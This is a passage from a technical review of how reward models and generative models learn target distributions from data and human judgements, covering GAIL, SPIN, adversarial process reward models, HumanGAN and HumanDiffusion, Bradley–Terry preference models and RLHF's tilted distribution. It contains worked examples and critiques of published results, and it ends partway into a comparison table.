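V is the expected total reward, α denotes the reward's parameters, and ψ is a penalty on them. The reward updates raise F and the policy updates lower it. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a smooth reward, and an environment whose long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting state. It also requires F to be strongly concave in α, meaning it curves downwards enough to have a single clear peak. Developers can usually ensure this by choosing a suitable ψ.

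The algorithms train the reward to a set accuracy before each policy step, which avoids the lag that makes simple GANs circle their solution. The error after T policy steps shrinks like 1/√T for most of the algorithms and like 1/T for the fastest. The constants can be large because several bounds grow with 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99.

The guarantee is that no reward in the chosen class separates the final policy from the expert by more than the largest value of ψ plus a small error. If the class is narrow, quite different policies can satisfy this bound, as with the limited discriminators that Arora and colleagues analysed.

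When the policy equals the expert, the two V terms in the objective cancel for every α, leaving only −ψ(α). The best α therefore minimizes the penalty ψ. If ψ is the squared size of the parameters and the reward is linear, the final reward is zero everywhere, whatever the expert was trying to achieve.

### Self-play in language models

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, adapted the adversarial game to text. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already had supervised training on example responses. In each round, the current model writes its own response y′ to a prompt whose example response is y. The next model then trains to lower

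log(1 + e^(−t)), where t = λ log[new(y)/old(y)] − λ log[new(y′)/old(y′)]

Here new(y) and old(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to y, and λ controls how far the model moves. The discriminator's score for a response y is λ log(new(y)/old(y)), so training the discriminator produces the next generator directly.

Chen and colleagues prove that a model matching the data is an optimum of this objective. They also prove that any other model fails to be one for some suitable λ, provided that the model can represent the data distribution. If each round reaches its own optimum, the update is

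new(y) ∝ old(y) · (data(y)/old(y))^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the model reaches the data distribution in one round. With λ = 2, it moves more slowly. If it starts by recommending option 2 in 80% of cases and option 3 in the rest, it recommends option 2 in 69% of cases after one round and 62% after two, and the share approaches 55% with further rounds.

When λ is below 1/2, each round overshoots the data distribution by more than the last, although that distribution is still a fixed point of the update. With λ = 0.4, for example, the share of option 2 goes from 80% to 17%, then 95%, then 2%. Real training doesn't solve each round exactly, so it may be more stable than this. Chen and colleagues suggest raising λ as the model approaches the data.

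SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The gains shrank with each round, as expected near convergence. But benchmark scores don't measure distance to the data distribution, and a model can stop improving for other reasons. Further supervised training on the same dataset added less than one point. Its ideal solution is also the data distribution, so the difference in gains must come from how the two methods approach it.

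Chen and colleagues describe the target as human data, but the dialogues they used came from OpenAI models. A model that matched these dialogues perfectly would reproduce the OpenAI models' responses, which are not necessarily what people find acceptable. SPIN's new and old models would then be identical, so its score, like GAIL's, would be the same for every response.

### A game about correctness

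The reward can stay informative if the discriminator learns something other than where an output came from. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a reward model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. A generator rewrites correct steps to introduce errors, and an automatic checker compares each rewritten step with a reference solution to decide whether it is still correct. The generator receives 1 for an incorrect step that the reward model accepts, 0 for an incorrect step that it rejects, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The reward model receives 1 for a right judgment and −1 for a wrong one.

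Unlike a GAN's generator, which succeeds by copying the real data, this generator receives a reward of −1 for copying correct steps. The reward model's best verdict on a step depends on whether the step is correct, so it doesn't approach 1/2 as the generator improves. The reward model also trains on errors from earlier versions of the generator to prevent forgetting.

Juneja and colleagues used the resulting reward, together with a reward for correct final answers, to train another model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. It scored 86.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 80.0% when trained with the final-answer reward alone and 83.0% with the strongest reward model trained without an adversary.

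The reward model also helped language models choose between candidate steps, but by how much is less clear. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing reward model, but weighting their published scores equally across five benchmarks and four language models gives about 2.3. At least one of their averages looks wrong. For Gemma-3-27B, the competing reward model beats a prompting method on four of five benchmarks and trails by 0.9 points on the other, yet its reported average is 7.6 points lower.

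The reward model still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced such errors. Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had earlier looked for a reward model's weaknesses by using disagreement between several reward models to find adversarial examples.

Juneja and colleagues also claim that their training converges at a steady rate to a unique equilibrium. The proof requires the two players' combined updates to pull towards one point. They infer this from penalties that make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy, but such penalties don't guarantee it in general. If each player gains by moving in the same direction as the other, and this effect is stronger than the penalties, the players can push each other away from the equilibrium. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues say they don't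 claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

### Keeping every output possible does not prevent collapse

A generator that repeated one kind of error would teach the reward model little. Juneja and colleagues argue that their penalties rule this out. With a KL penalty of weight τ for leaving the initial model, the generator's ideal policy is

π(y) = initial(y) · exp(V(y)/τ) / Z

where V(y) is the expected payoff of output y and Z rescales the total to one. If the initial model gives every output a positive probability, so does π. This property is called *full support*, and the paper concludes from it that the generator cannot collapse.

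The first part is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose two incorrect steps are equally likely at the start, and the reward model accepts one 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time. The difference in expected reward is 0.7. With τ = 0.1, the first step becomes about 1,100 (e⁷) times as likely as the second, so it receives 99.9% of the probability even though both steps still have nonzero probability.

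| Penalty weight | Share of the less rewarded step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.09% |
| 0.02 | about 1 in 1.6 million billion |

The last row is closest to the actual training, which used τ = 0.01 and an entropy bonus of the same weight. When the initial probabilities are equal, the two weights add. Juneja and colleagues note that the policy concentrates on the highest payoffs as τ approaches zero, but they don't calculate how strong this effect is at τ = 0.01.

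Full support is also too easy to achieve. Language models normally convert scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so even a model that repeats itself almost constantly gives every possible output some positive probability. A useful guarantee would have to set a minimum probability for each output that matters. For example, keeping the second step at 10% or more requires a penalty weight of about 0.32.

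The entropy bonus may still help in practice. When Juneja and colleagues removed it, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 80.9%. That experiment measured how well the reward model guided another model's solutions, not how varied the generator's errors were.

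## Can people's judgements teach a model outputs beyond its training data?

A model that imitates past approvals never recommends option 1, because those approvals don't include it. One remedy is to show people the model's own outputs and ask whether they are acceptable. Fujii and colleagues tried this with synthetic speech, aiming for a generator that covers everything listeners accept as a human voice, whether or not a real person could have produced it. Later papers call this range the *human-acceptable distribution*.

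### Listeners in place of the discriminator

HumanGAN keeps the generator of a GAN and replaces the discriminator with people. D(x) is now the degree to which listeners accept sound x as natural, from 0 to 1, and training tries to raise

V = Σ D(G(z)), summing over the generated sounds

Real recordings don't appear in this objective. A neural discriminator would supply the gradient of D, but listeners can only give answers. HumanGAN therefore estimates the gradient with natural evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to an output and checks which ones help:

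1. Take a generated sound x and draw a random change Δx from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.
2. Play a listener x + Δx and x − Δx. The listener's answer on a five-point scale becomes a number ΔD, from 1 (the first is much more natural) to −1 (the second is).
3. Repeat with R different changes and combine the answers:

gradient of D at x ≈ 1/(2σR) · Σ ΔD · Δx

4. Pass this gradient back through the generator's network in the usual way.

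For example, if Δx is (0.8, −0.3) and the answer is 0.5, the pair adds (0.4, −0.15) to the sum. The constant should contain σ² instead of σ, as it does in a follow-up paper, but this makes no difference here because the experiment used σ = 1. Choosing σ took some trial and error, because listeners can't hear a difference if it is too small and the gradient becomes inaccurate if it is too large.

### A wider region in two dimensions

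The experiment used recordings of 199 female speakers saying the Japanese vowel /a/. Fujii and colleagues reduced the 513 numbers describing each voice's spectrum to two, which gave its position along the two directions in which the voices differed most. They scaled both numbers to have a variance of 1 across the recordings. They copied all other features from one average-sounding speaker.

They then had 96 listeners rate points on a grid across this space, with at least five listeners per point. Listeners accepted sounds well outside the range of the recordings. This is the most reliable result in the paper because it doesn't depend on training a model. However, the space covers only a small part of what a voice can be, and the sounds outside the recorded range lie further along directions in which real voices already differ.

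The generator produced 100 sounds for training. In each of four iterations, listeners compared five pairs for each sound, making 2,000 comparisons in total. The sounds moved towards the better-rated parts of the map. Acceptance also rose for sounds made from noise that training had not used, so the improvement extended beyond the 100 training sounds.

Fujii and colleagues conclude that HumanGAN can represent the human-acceptable distribution, but rising acceptance doesn't show this. The objective depends only on average acceptance, so a generator that makes only the most acceptable sounds is optimal, even if it repeats a single sound. A GAN's discriminator lowers a sound's score when the generator makes it too often, but listeners don't. HumanGAN therefore avoids a GAN's cycling, but it also lacks a GAN's incentive to produce varied sounds.

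Fujii and colleagues report that a generator that starts near the peak of acceptance collapses onto it. If it starts far away, both sounds in a pair are equally unnatural and the gradient vanishes. They used real data to initialise the generator, and redrew its random starting weights until its outputs covered the well-rated part of the listeners' map. They ran only four iterations, so much of the final spread may have come from this initialisation.

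*HumanACGAN* (Ueda, Fujii and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to classes, so that a user can request a particular vowel. The generator receives a label, /i/ or /e/, and listeners judge which sound in each pair is more natural and which is more like the labelled vowel. Training maximises naturalness plus λ times class acceptability, with λ = 2. Listeners can accept the same sound as either vowel, whereas a classifier's probabilities have to sum to one across the classes.

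People again accepted a wider range of outputs than the data covered, and acceptance rose for both vowels, including for outputs generated from new noise inputs. But the objective is still an average, and Ueda and colleagues say that mode collapse, vanishing gradients and poor scaling remain problems.

### Climbing and sampling

A small example shows why following the gradient of D can't recover a wide distribution. Suppose a single number x describes each sound, the recordings have mean 0 and variance 1, and listeners accept a sound with probability D(x) = exp(−x²/18), which falls slowly with distance from the mean. At x = 3, well outside most of the data, listeners still accept 61% of sounds.

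Gradient ascent on D eventually moves every sound to x = 0. Acceptance is then 100%, but the variance is zero, so the generator covers a narrower range of sounds than the recordings did.

Sampling needs a target distribution. Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023), in *HumanDiffusion*, chose D(x)/Z, which is the rescaled acceptance target from the opening section. They drew samples with Langevin dynamics, which adds fresh Gaussian noise r at every step:

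x_new = x + (ε²/2) · ∇log D(x) + ε · r

The gradient of log D doesn't depend on Z, so computing it doesn't require adding up acceptance over every possible sound. In the example, the gradient is −x/9. At each step, it shrinks the variance by a fraction ε²/9, while the noise adds ε². The two balance when the variance is 9, so the distribution settles there even though individual points keep moving.

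Average acceptance in this example would be 71%, compared with 95% for the recordings and 100% after climbing.

### What HumanDiffusion achieved

HumanDiffusion uses ∇log D, which equals ∇D/D, so it needs the level of acceptance, D, as well as its slope. Listeners therefore rated both sounds in each pair instead of only comparing them. Ueda and colleagues chose three random points around each of 100 recordings and made 20 pairs per point, and 150 listeners rated the resulting 6,000 pairs. That is three times as many pairs as HumanGAN used, but HumanGAN needs new answers at every iteration. In HumanDiffusion, a small network learned D and its gradient from this data, so sampling needed no further ratings.

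The vowel was again /a/, in the same kind of two-dimensional space. The generated sounds had variances of 9.2 and 8.9, against 1 for the recordings. In a listening test with 40 people, the generated sounds averaged 69 out of 100, close to the recordings' 73. Ueda and colleagues trained a HumanGAN on the network's gradients for 10,000 iterations, and it collapsed.

The ratings are good evidence that people accept a much wider range of sounds than the recordings contain. It is less certain that the samples follow D(x)/Z. Far from the recordings, the measured gradient was almost zero, so nothing brought back points that drifted there. Ueda and colleagues added a pull towards the real recordings; without it, sampling didn't converge in preliminary tests. Someone has to choose the strength of this pull, which partly determines where the distribution ends. The pull also affected the HumanGAN comparison,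 which used the same adjusted gradients.

The pull probably mattered a lot, because listeners' answers gave little gradient beyond about 5 on either axis. Under the published settings, the rated points scatter around the recordings with a standard deviation of 10, so only about one in seven would fall within 5 on both axes.

The sampling settings are also hard to reconcile with the result. With the published step size, ε = 0.0001, the noise from all 100,000 steps would typically move a point by only 0.03. If the published figure is really ε², noise alone would raise the variance from 1 to 11, so a variance of 9 would be weak evidence of listeners' preferences.

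### Noise from the judges

Sampling can also get its randomness from people's inconsistency. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, a participant sees the current stimulus and a random alternative, and the one they choose becomes the next current stimulus. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, assume that people choose the stimulus with the higher utility (how well it fits the request), after some random error. For a standard form of error, the chance of choosing stimulus 1 over stimulus 2 is

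1 / (1 + exp(−γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)))

where ℓ is utility and γ is larger when choices are less noisy. In the long run, the chain visits each stimulus in proportion to exp(γℓ). If ℓ is the logarithm of acceptance and γ = 1, this is again rescaled acceptance.

If two sounds have acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a listener with γ = 1 chooses the better one 75% of the time, so a chain that moves only between these two spends 75% of its time at the better sound. If nine such listeners vote on each choice, the better sound wins 95% of the votes, and the chain spends 95% of its time there. Combining more opinions is normally good practice, but here it makes the chain favor the better sound more strongly instead of sampling the sounds in proportion to their acceptance probabilities.

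Harrison and colleagues found that averaging helped in their own method, where participants move a slider along one dimension at a time. When people chose colours for words such as "lavender", using the average of ten slider positions at each step produced colours that other people rated as better matches. Their musical experiment is more relevant to coverage, because many different chords sound pleasant to Western listeners. The sampler found several separate peaks, including familiar major chords, and chords from the highest peaks got better ratings than ordinary samples.

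### Has anyone scaled the idea?

HumanGAN's gradient estimate becomes much worse as the number of dimensions grows. Five random changes are enough to span a two-dimensional space, but in the original 513 dimensions they would capture only about 1% of the gradient's squared length on average, so training would need far more answers per sound. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) applies a similar method to a policy's parameters, using people's preferences between the original policy and a perturbed one. It needs no reward model, but it is still a form of hill climbing.

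Another approach is to search within a model that already produces good outputs. Harrison and colleagues searched along ten directions in the internal space of StyleGAN, an image generator, and found highly rated faces for words such as "serious" after one pass through them. *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) describes similar searches in text-to-speech models, for example to match a voice to a face. However, participants in the StyleGAN experiment could choose only among faces that the generator could already make. The results also reflected biases in its training data, including a prevalence of white faces.

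No work published since 2025 appears to have scaled up HumanGAN or HumanDiffusion with human judges. The closest relative is probably Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, who also recover a whole distribution instead of its peak. When people compare randomly drawn candidates, the winners are more spread out than the target, because a poor candidate can still beat a worse one. Mikkola and colleagues derive the correction:

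∇log target(x) = τ(x) · ∇log winners(x)

where τ(x) is a positive factor that varies from place to place. They estimate it from the comparisons, then sample with Langevin dynamics.

The experiments used targets with up to 16 dimensions and 1,000 comparisons per dimension. On targets with two to four dimensions, the method at least halved the previous best method's error by one measure. On the 16-dimensional target, the error fell only from 5.50 to 5.00. The judges were simulated, except in one test where a language model answered 220 questions about Californian houses. The method also requires knowing how noisy the judge is. If a judge prefers A to B three times out of four, A could be three times as probable as B, or nine times as probable if the judge is twice as noisy.

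*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) adapts sampling with people by having multimodal language models make the choices instead of participants. The answers are much cheaper to collect, but the samples represent the model's choices, which may differ from what people accept.

A model trained only on data may already capture much of what people accept. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared scores from image and video generators with people's judgements of naturalness. The five best generators had a median correlation of 0.82 with those judgements, and models with no preference training also showed high agreement. The contrast between imitating data and learning acceptance may therefore be less sharp for these models than the vowel experiments suggest. But ranking two given images is easier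 than generating acceptable ones outside the data, and De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* that a model represents validity less reliably there.

De Santi and colleagues instead use an automatic verifier, such as a program that checks a molecule's bonds. Their method maximises entropy, a measure of spread, among the outputs that the verifier accepts. With a perfect verifier, it would ideally produce a uniform distribution over all valid designs, however narrow the original model was. Most real verifiers miss some invalid designs, so the practical version adds a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. In a molecular design test, it increased the variety of molecular shapes and preserved validity better than earlier exploration methods.

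Even a perfect judge can assess only the outputs it receives. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) studies models that repeatedly generate designs, check them and train on the valid ones. Ordinary sampling mostly returns designs the model is already likely to generate. When few directions lead to new valid designs, the chance of drawing a useful example can be exponentially small, so the method has to search for them deliberately.

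## What does a reward model trained on comparisons converge to?

Mikkola and colleagues had to assume how noisy the judge was to turn comparisons into a distribution. Language model developers usually turn comparisons into a reward model instead, and the standard method also assumes something about this noise. When the assumption holds and the comparisons cover enough outputs, the scores converge to the annotators' preferences, except for one unknown number per input that determines which outputs are acceptable.

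### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same kind of choice rule as sampling with people, with reward in place of utility. For an input x and two outputs a and b, an annotator prefers a with probability

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

An output that scores one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts r to lower the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

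−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

Suppose a beats b in 75% of comparisons. The average loss is then lowest when a's score exceeds b's by log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. With 100 comparisons of this pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23, and with 10,000 comparisons about 0.023.

To cover outputs that nobody compared, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features of the input and output. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and θ is the true list of weights, the estimate from n comparisons satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

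‖θ_estimate − θ‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for a single pair. But the subscript Σ means the formula measures error only along directions in which the compared outputs differed. If no two compared outputs differed in politeness, the bound doesn't limit the error in the politeness weight, however large n is. Similarly, if annotators compare options 1 to 3 only with one another, and options 4 and 5 only with each other, then without shared features the data don't determine whether option 1 is better than option 4.

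Poor coverage matters most when a policy picks the option with the highest score. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons n, there are problems where this policy falls at least 0.1 short of the best average reward. For example, an option that wins its only comparison gets the highest score the model allows. They recommend lowering the scores of options that are rare in the data. Under a coverage condition, the shortfall then also shrinks like 1/√n.

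### Comparisons do not reveal a threshold

The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same input, so adding any function c(x) of the input to the reward does not change the fit to the data.

Suppose an expert accepts a recommendation with probability σ(u), where u is its quality relative to the expert's threshold. All three candidates are above the threshold in case A and below it in case B.

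| | First candidate | Second candidate | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: quality u | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Case A: chance of acceptance | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Case B: quality u | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Case B: chance of acceptance | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Either case: centred reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In both cases, the first candidate beats the second 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time, and the second beats the third 73% of the time. Comparisons within each case therefore can't tell the two cases apart. A neural network will still give the cases different average scores, but these depend on its starting weights and on how it generalises from other inputs. Asking annotators to compare outputs for different inputs, which Zhu and colleagues' analysis allows, would put both cases on one scale, but the threshold's position on that scale would still be unknown.

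Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the feedback the *feasible set*. Most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. This approach also shows whether the feedback is enough for a particular use. If the system must recommend one of the three candidates, every feasible reward ranks them in the same order, so the ambiguity causes no loss. If it must decide whether to recommend anything, recommending is better under some feasible rewards and staying silent is better under others. More comparisons of the same kind would not reduce the worst-case loss.

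### Adding a "reject all" option

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply the missing threshold by letting annotators reject every candidate. They fix the score of rejection at zero, so an annotator who sees J candidates chooses candidate i with probability

exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

and rejects them all with probability 1 over the same denominator. R_i is now the log-odds of choosing candidate i over rejecting everything, and a positive score means "acceptable". In the example, an annotator who saw all three candidates would reject them 3% of the time in case A and 64% of the time in case B. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for "neither response is valid", but its developers used it only to discard data.

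Rho and Lee tested the method with simulated annotators. A small language model wrote two continuations for each of 12,000 film-review openings. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and those scoring above 0 counted as acceptable. A program then added random noise to both scores and to the rejection option's score of 0, and chose the option with the highest result.

They used the resulting reward model for best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. A false acceptance occurred when the reward model scored the returned output above zero but the classifier scored it below zero. False acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although average quality also improved. Choosing the highest of many estimated scores favours outputs whose scores are too high.

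To counter this, Rho and Lee split the 32 outputs into two batches of 16 and skipped the second batch if the best output in the first passed a threshold. The stricter version used thresholds of about 0.60 after 16 outputs and 0.75 after 32.

| Method | False acceptances | Accepted outputs that were good | Good outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Two batches, threshold 0 | 225 | 87.0% | 95.4% |
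| Two batches, raised threshold | 63 | 94.3% | 65.7% |

(The counts behind each row total 2,000, although Rho and Lee describe 1,000 test prompts, so the percentages are safer to rely on.)

The 70% reduction in false acceptances came from raising the threshold, not from the learned zero alone, and the higher threshold also led the system to withhold about a third of the good outputs. All three methods used the same reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much better that model is than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with a threshold chosen afterwards. The simulated annotators also had the same threshold for every prompt, although the method's main attraction is that it can learn a different one for each.

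The threshold also depends on how developers prepare the data. Suppose annotators see two candidates, choose each 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time. If developers rebalance the data so that half the records are rejections, a formula from Rho and Lee implies that every score falls by log 9, or about 2.2. A candidate that an annotator would choose over rejection nine times in ten would then be exactly at the threshold.

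The model also assumes that the noise in each candidate's score is independent, which is implausible for near-duplicates. An annotator who sees only the first candidate from case B would reject it 73% of the time. If ten near-identical wordings of it appeared together, the formula would predict that the annotator rejects all ten only 21% of the time.

### When annotators disagree

So far, all annotators have had the same preferences. Suppose instead that they disagree about three replies to a question about a proposed law. Reply A supports the law, reply B avoids the question, and reply C opposes the law. Half the annotators prefer A to B and B to C, and would accept only A. The other half have the reverse preferences and would accept only C.

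Every pair then splits 50–50, and the fitted reward gives all three replies the same score, even though no annotator is indifferent between them. B, which nobody would accept, scores as high as A and C, each of which half the annotators would accept. The Bradley–Terry model fits these comparisons perfectly, so a good fit isn't evidence that annotators agree. Clinicians who disagree about a treatment could produce the same pattern. With an uneven split, later training can almost eliminate the minority's preferred reply, which researchers call *preference collapse*.

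Which group an annotator belongs to is an example of *hidden context*, the subject of *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023): something that affects the choice but is missing from the data. Recording who made each comparison helps, but the reward model still needs a rule for combining people's preferences. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a single reward R together with a trust value α for each annotator:

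P(annotator k prefers a to b) = σ(α_k · (R(a) − R(b)))

A positive α means the annotator tends to agree with R, a value near zero means the choices are close to random, and a negative α means the annotator tends to choose the worse option. Reversing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot show which group is right. Training starts with equal trust in every annotator, and the majority then determines the sign. In simulations where most annotators were reliable, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time.

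This works well when the minority is mistaken or malicious. But if 60% of annotators supported the law and 40% opposed it, the method would probably learn the supporters' ranking and give the opponents negative trust, treating a real difference of opinion as a consistent error.

### When annotators miss the difference

Annotators who share the same values can still choose almost at random because they don't notice a difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one output over another as

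η + β · (true difference in reward)

β is the amount of attention that reaches the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever output appears first. The data reveal only the total. With η = 0, log-odds of 0.2 could come from a small difference of 0.2 that annotators see clearly (β = 1), or a large difference of 2 that they mostly miss (β = 0.1). The number of labels needed to find the better output grows like 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels.

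If β were the same for every pair, all the scores would shrink in proportion and the ranking would stay correct. If β varies between pairs, the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data. In an example from Xing, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting of the example's scale, annotators choose as follows:

| Comparison | True difference | Share choosing the better output |
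|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. Yet when all pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. This is because the Bradley–Terry fit then orders outputs by their average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. If developers collected only a third as many comparisons of B with C, the reward model would converge to a ranking with A first, even if annotators still preferred each output at the same rates.

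No set of scores can reproduce these choices exactly. For any scores, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations that generated votes from a single score per model (p = 0.008). This is fairly good evidence against a single score, but the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The data also combine votes from many people on many prompts, which can create cycles without any lapse of attention.

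A low rate of cycles doesn't show that the scores measure quality, because a consistent bias produces no cycles. If annotators always favour familiar formats, for example, the reward model gives those formats higher scores.

Xing suggests recording how long annotators take to choose. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, responses took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice, by contrast, carried almost no information about the size of the difference. Judging bars is much simpler than judging text, so the pattern may be weaker for real preference data.

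### Treating preferences as probabilities

Even with consistent and attentive annotators, interpreting a reward as a distribution requires an assumption about how they choose. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, assume that the annotator has an implicit distribution p over outputs and prefers a to b with probability p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log p. If the comparisons cover every pair, the loss is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to p. In a simulation with 32,768 comparisons, a small network's reward recovered a distribution with two separate peaks.

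Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, assume that comparisons carry information about an ideal language model π*. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), apparently a retitled version of the same paper, states the assumption as

P(a beats b | x) = π*(a | x)^γ / (π*(a | x)^γ + π*(b | x)^γ)

where γ determines how strongly a difference in probability affects the annotator's choice. The Bradley–Terry reward is then γ log π* plus a constant. Dividing it by γ, exponentiating and rescaling the result to sum to one gives π*.

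The paper derives three training methods from this assumption. The first fits the policy directly to the comparisons, the second trains it to reproduce a reward model's predicted preferences, and the third is RLHF with an added bonus for randomness. For the first, the theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average KL(π* ‖ policy) ≤ constant · (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, and the average is over inputs. The proof requires π* to be one of those policies, the scores to be bounded, and C to be finite. C compares the size of score errors on outputs that π* would produce with their size on the outputs that annotators saw.

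The bounds for all three methods shrink like 1/n. This is consistent with the slower 1/√n rate for the scores, because KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of small score errors. The constant in these bounds can be very large, since it grows exponentially with the bound on the scores. The proofs leave out the penalty for moving away from the base model, although the experiments use one.

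*Beyond RLHF* points out that earlier proofs mostly showed RLHF converging to the solution of its own objective, and that this doesn't justify the objective. Convergence to a separately defined target is a stronger result, but that target comes from the assumption that links preferences to probabilities.

### How much depends on the assumption

The value of γ has to be known in advance, like the judge's noise in Mikkola and colleagues' method. Suppose a case has two possible outputs, and the first wins 75% of comparisons.

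| Assumed γ | Target probability of the first output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 1/2 | 90% |
| 1/3 | 96% |

All three targets fit the comparisons perfectly. Developers choose γ, and *Beyond RLHF* gives its typical range as 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees convergence to the intended model only if the chosen value matches the annotators' behaviour.

The assumption also equates how good an output is with how often the ideal model should produce it, so π*, like rescaled acceptance, depends on how we count outputs. If a short reply ties with each of a million wordings of a longer one, π* gives the short reply a probability of about one in a million, whatever γ is.

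The theorem also does not recover the threshold of acceptability. With γ = 1, the target is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) in both case A and case B. A policy that converged exactly to this target would always recommend something in case B, where the expert would probably reject every candidate. For the question about the proposed law, the target gives each reply a probability of one third, so the policy would avoid the question a third of the time, which no annotator wants. The comparisons in this example satisfy the assumption exactly, and no statistical test on them could reveal the problem.

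*Beyond RLHF* defends the assumption by arguing that the Bradley–Terry model is already standard, that any guarantee requires some link between preferences and the target, and that existing methods rely on similar assumptions without stating them. These are reasonable arguments for making the assumption explicit, but they don't show that people's preferences fit it.

Other links lead to other targets. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) targets the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset. If developers drew pairs at random from the three candidates in case A, the winners would be distributed as (0.47, 0.33, 0.20), which is much more even than π* with γ = 1. This target also depends on which candidates developers show to annotators.

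Nobody knows π* for real annotators, so the experiments in *Beyond RLHF* measure win rates and don't settle which target is right. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred the modified RLHF's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary RLHF, a difference close to the noise with about 600 test samples. Fitting the policy directly to comparisons had a clearer lead over its closest competitor, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a general chat benchmark that adjusts for length, it won 53% of comparisons and DPO won 45%. A high win rate, like a high acceptance rate, doesn't show that a policy has converged to a distribution.

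## Which distribution does a model trained against the reward aim at?

In standard RLHF, the target distribution depends on the reward, the base model and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model. A small change in β or in the scores can turn a target that includes every acceptable output into one that consists almost entirely of a single output.

### The tilted distribution

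For a given input, RLHF usually trains a policy q to maximise

J(q) = Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · KL(q ‖ base)

The first term is the average reward and the second is the penalty. To find the best policy, define the *tilted distribution*

p_β(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_β

where Z_β is the sum of the numerator over all outputs. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log p_β(y) − β log base(y) + β log Z_β

When we substitute this into J, the terms containing the base model cancel, leaving

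J(q) = β log Z_β − β · KL(q ‖ p_β)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q is the tilted distribution, so the tilted distribution is the unique best policy. Maximising J is the same as minimising reverse KL to the tilted distribution. Dymetman points out that this equivalence also holds when the policy can represent only some distributions.

In the running example, with a reward of 1 for options 1 to 3 and 0 for the others, four policies compare as follows.

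| Policy | Average reward | KL from base | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
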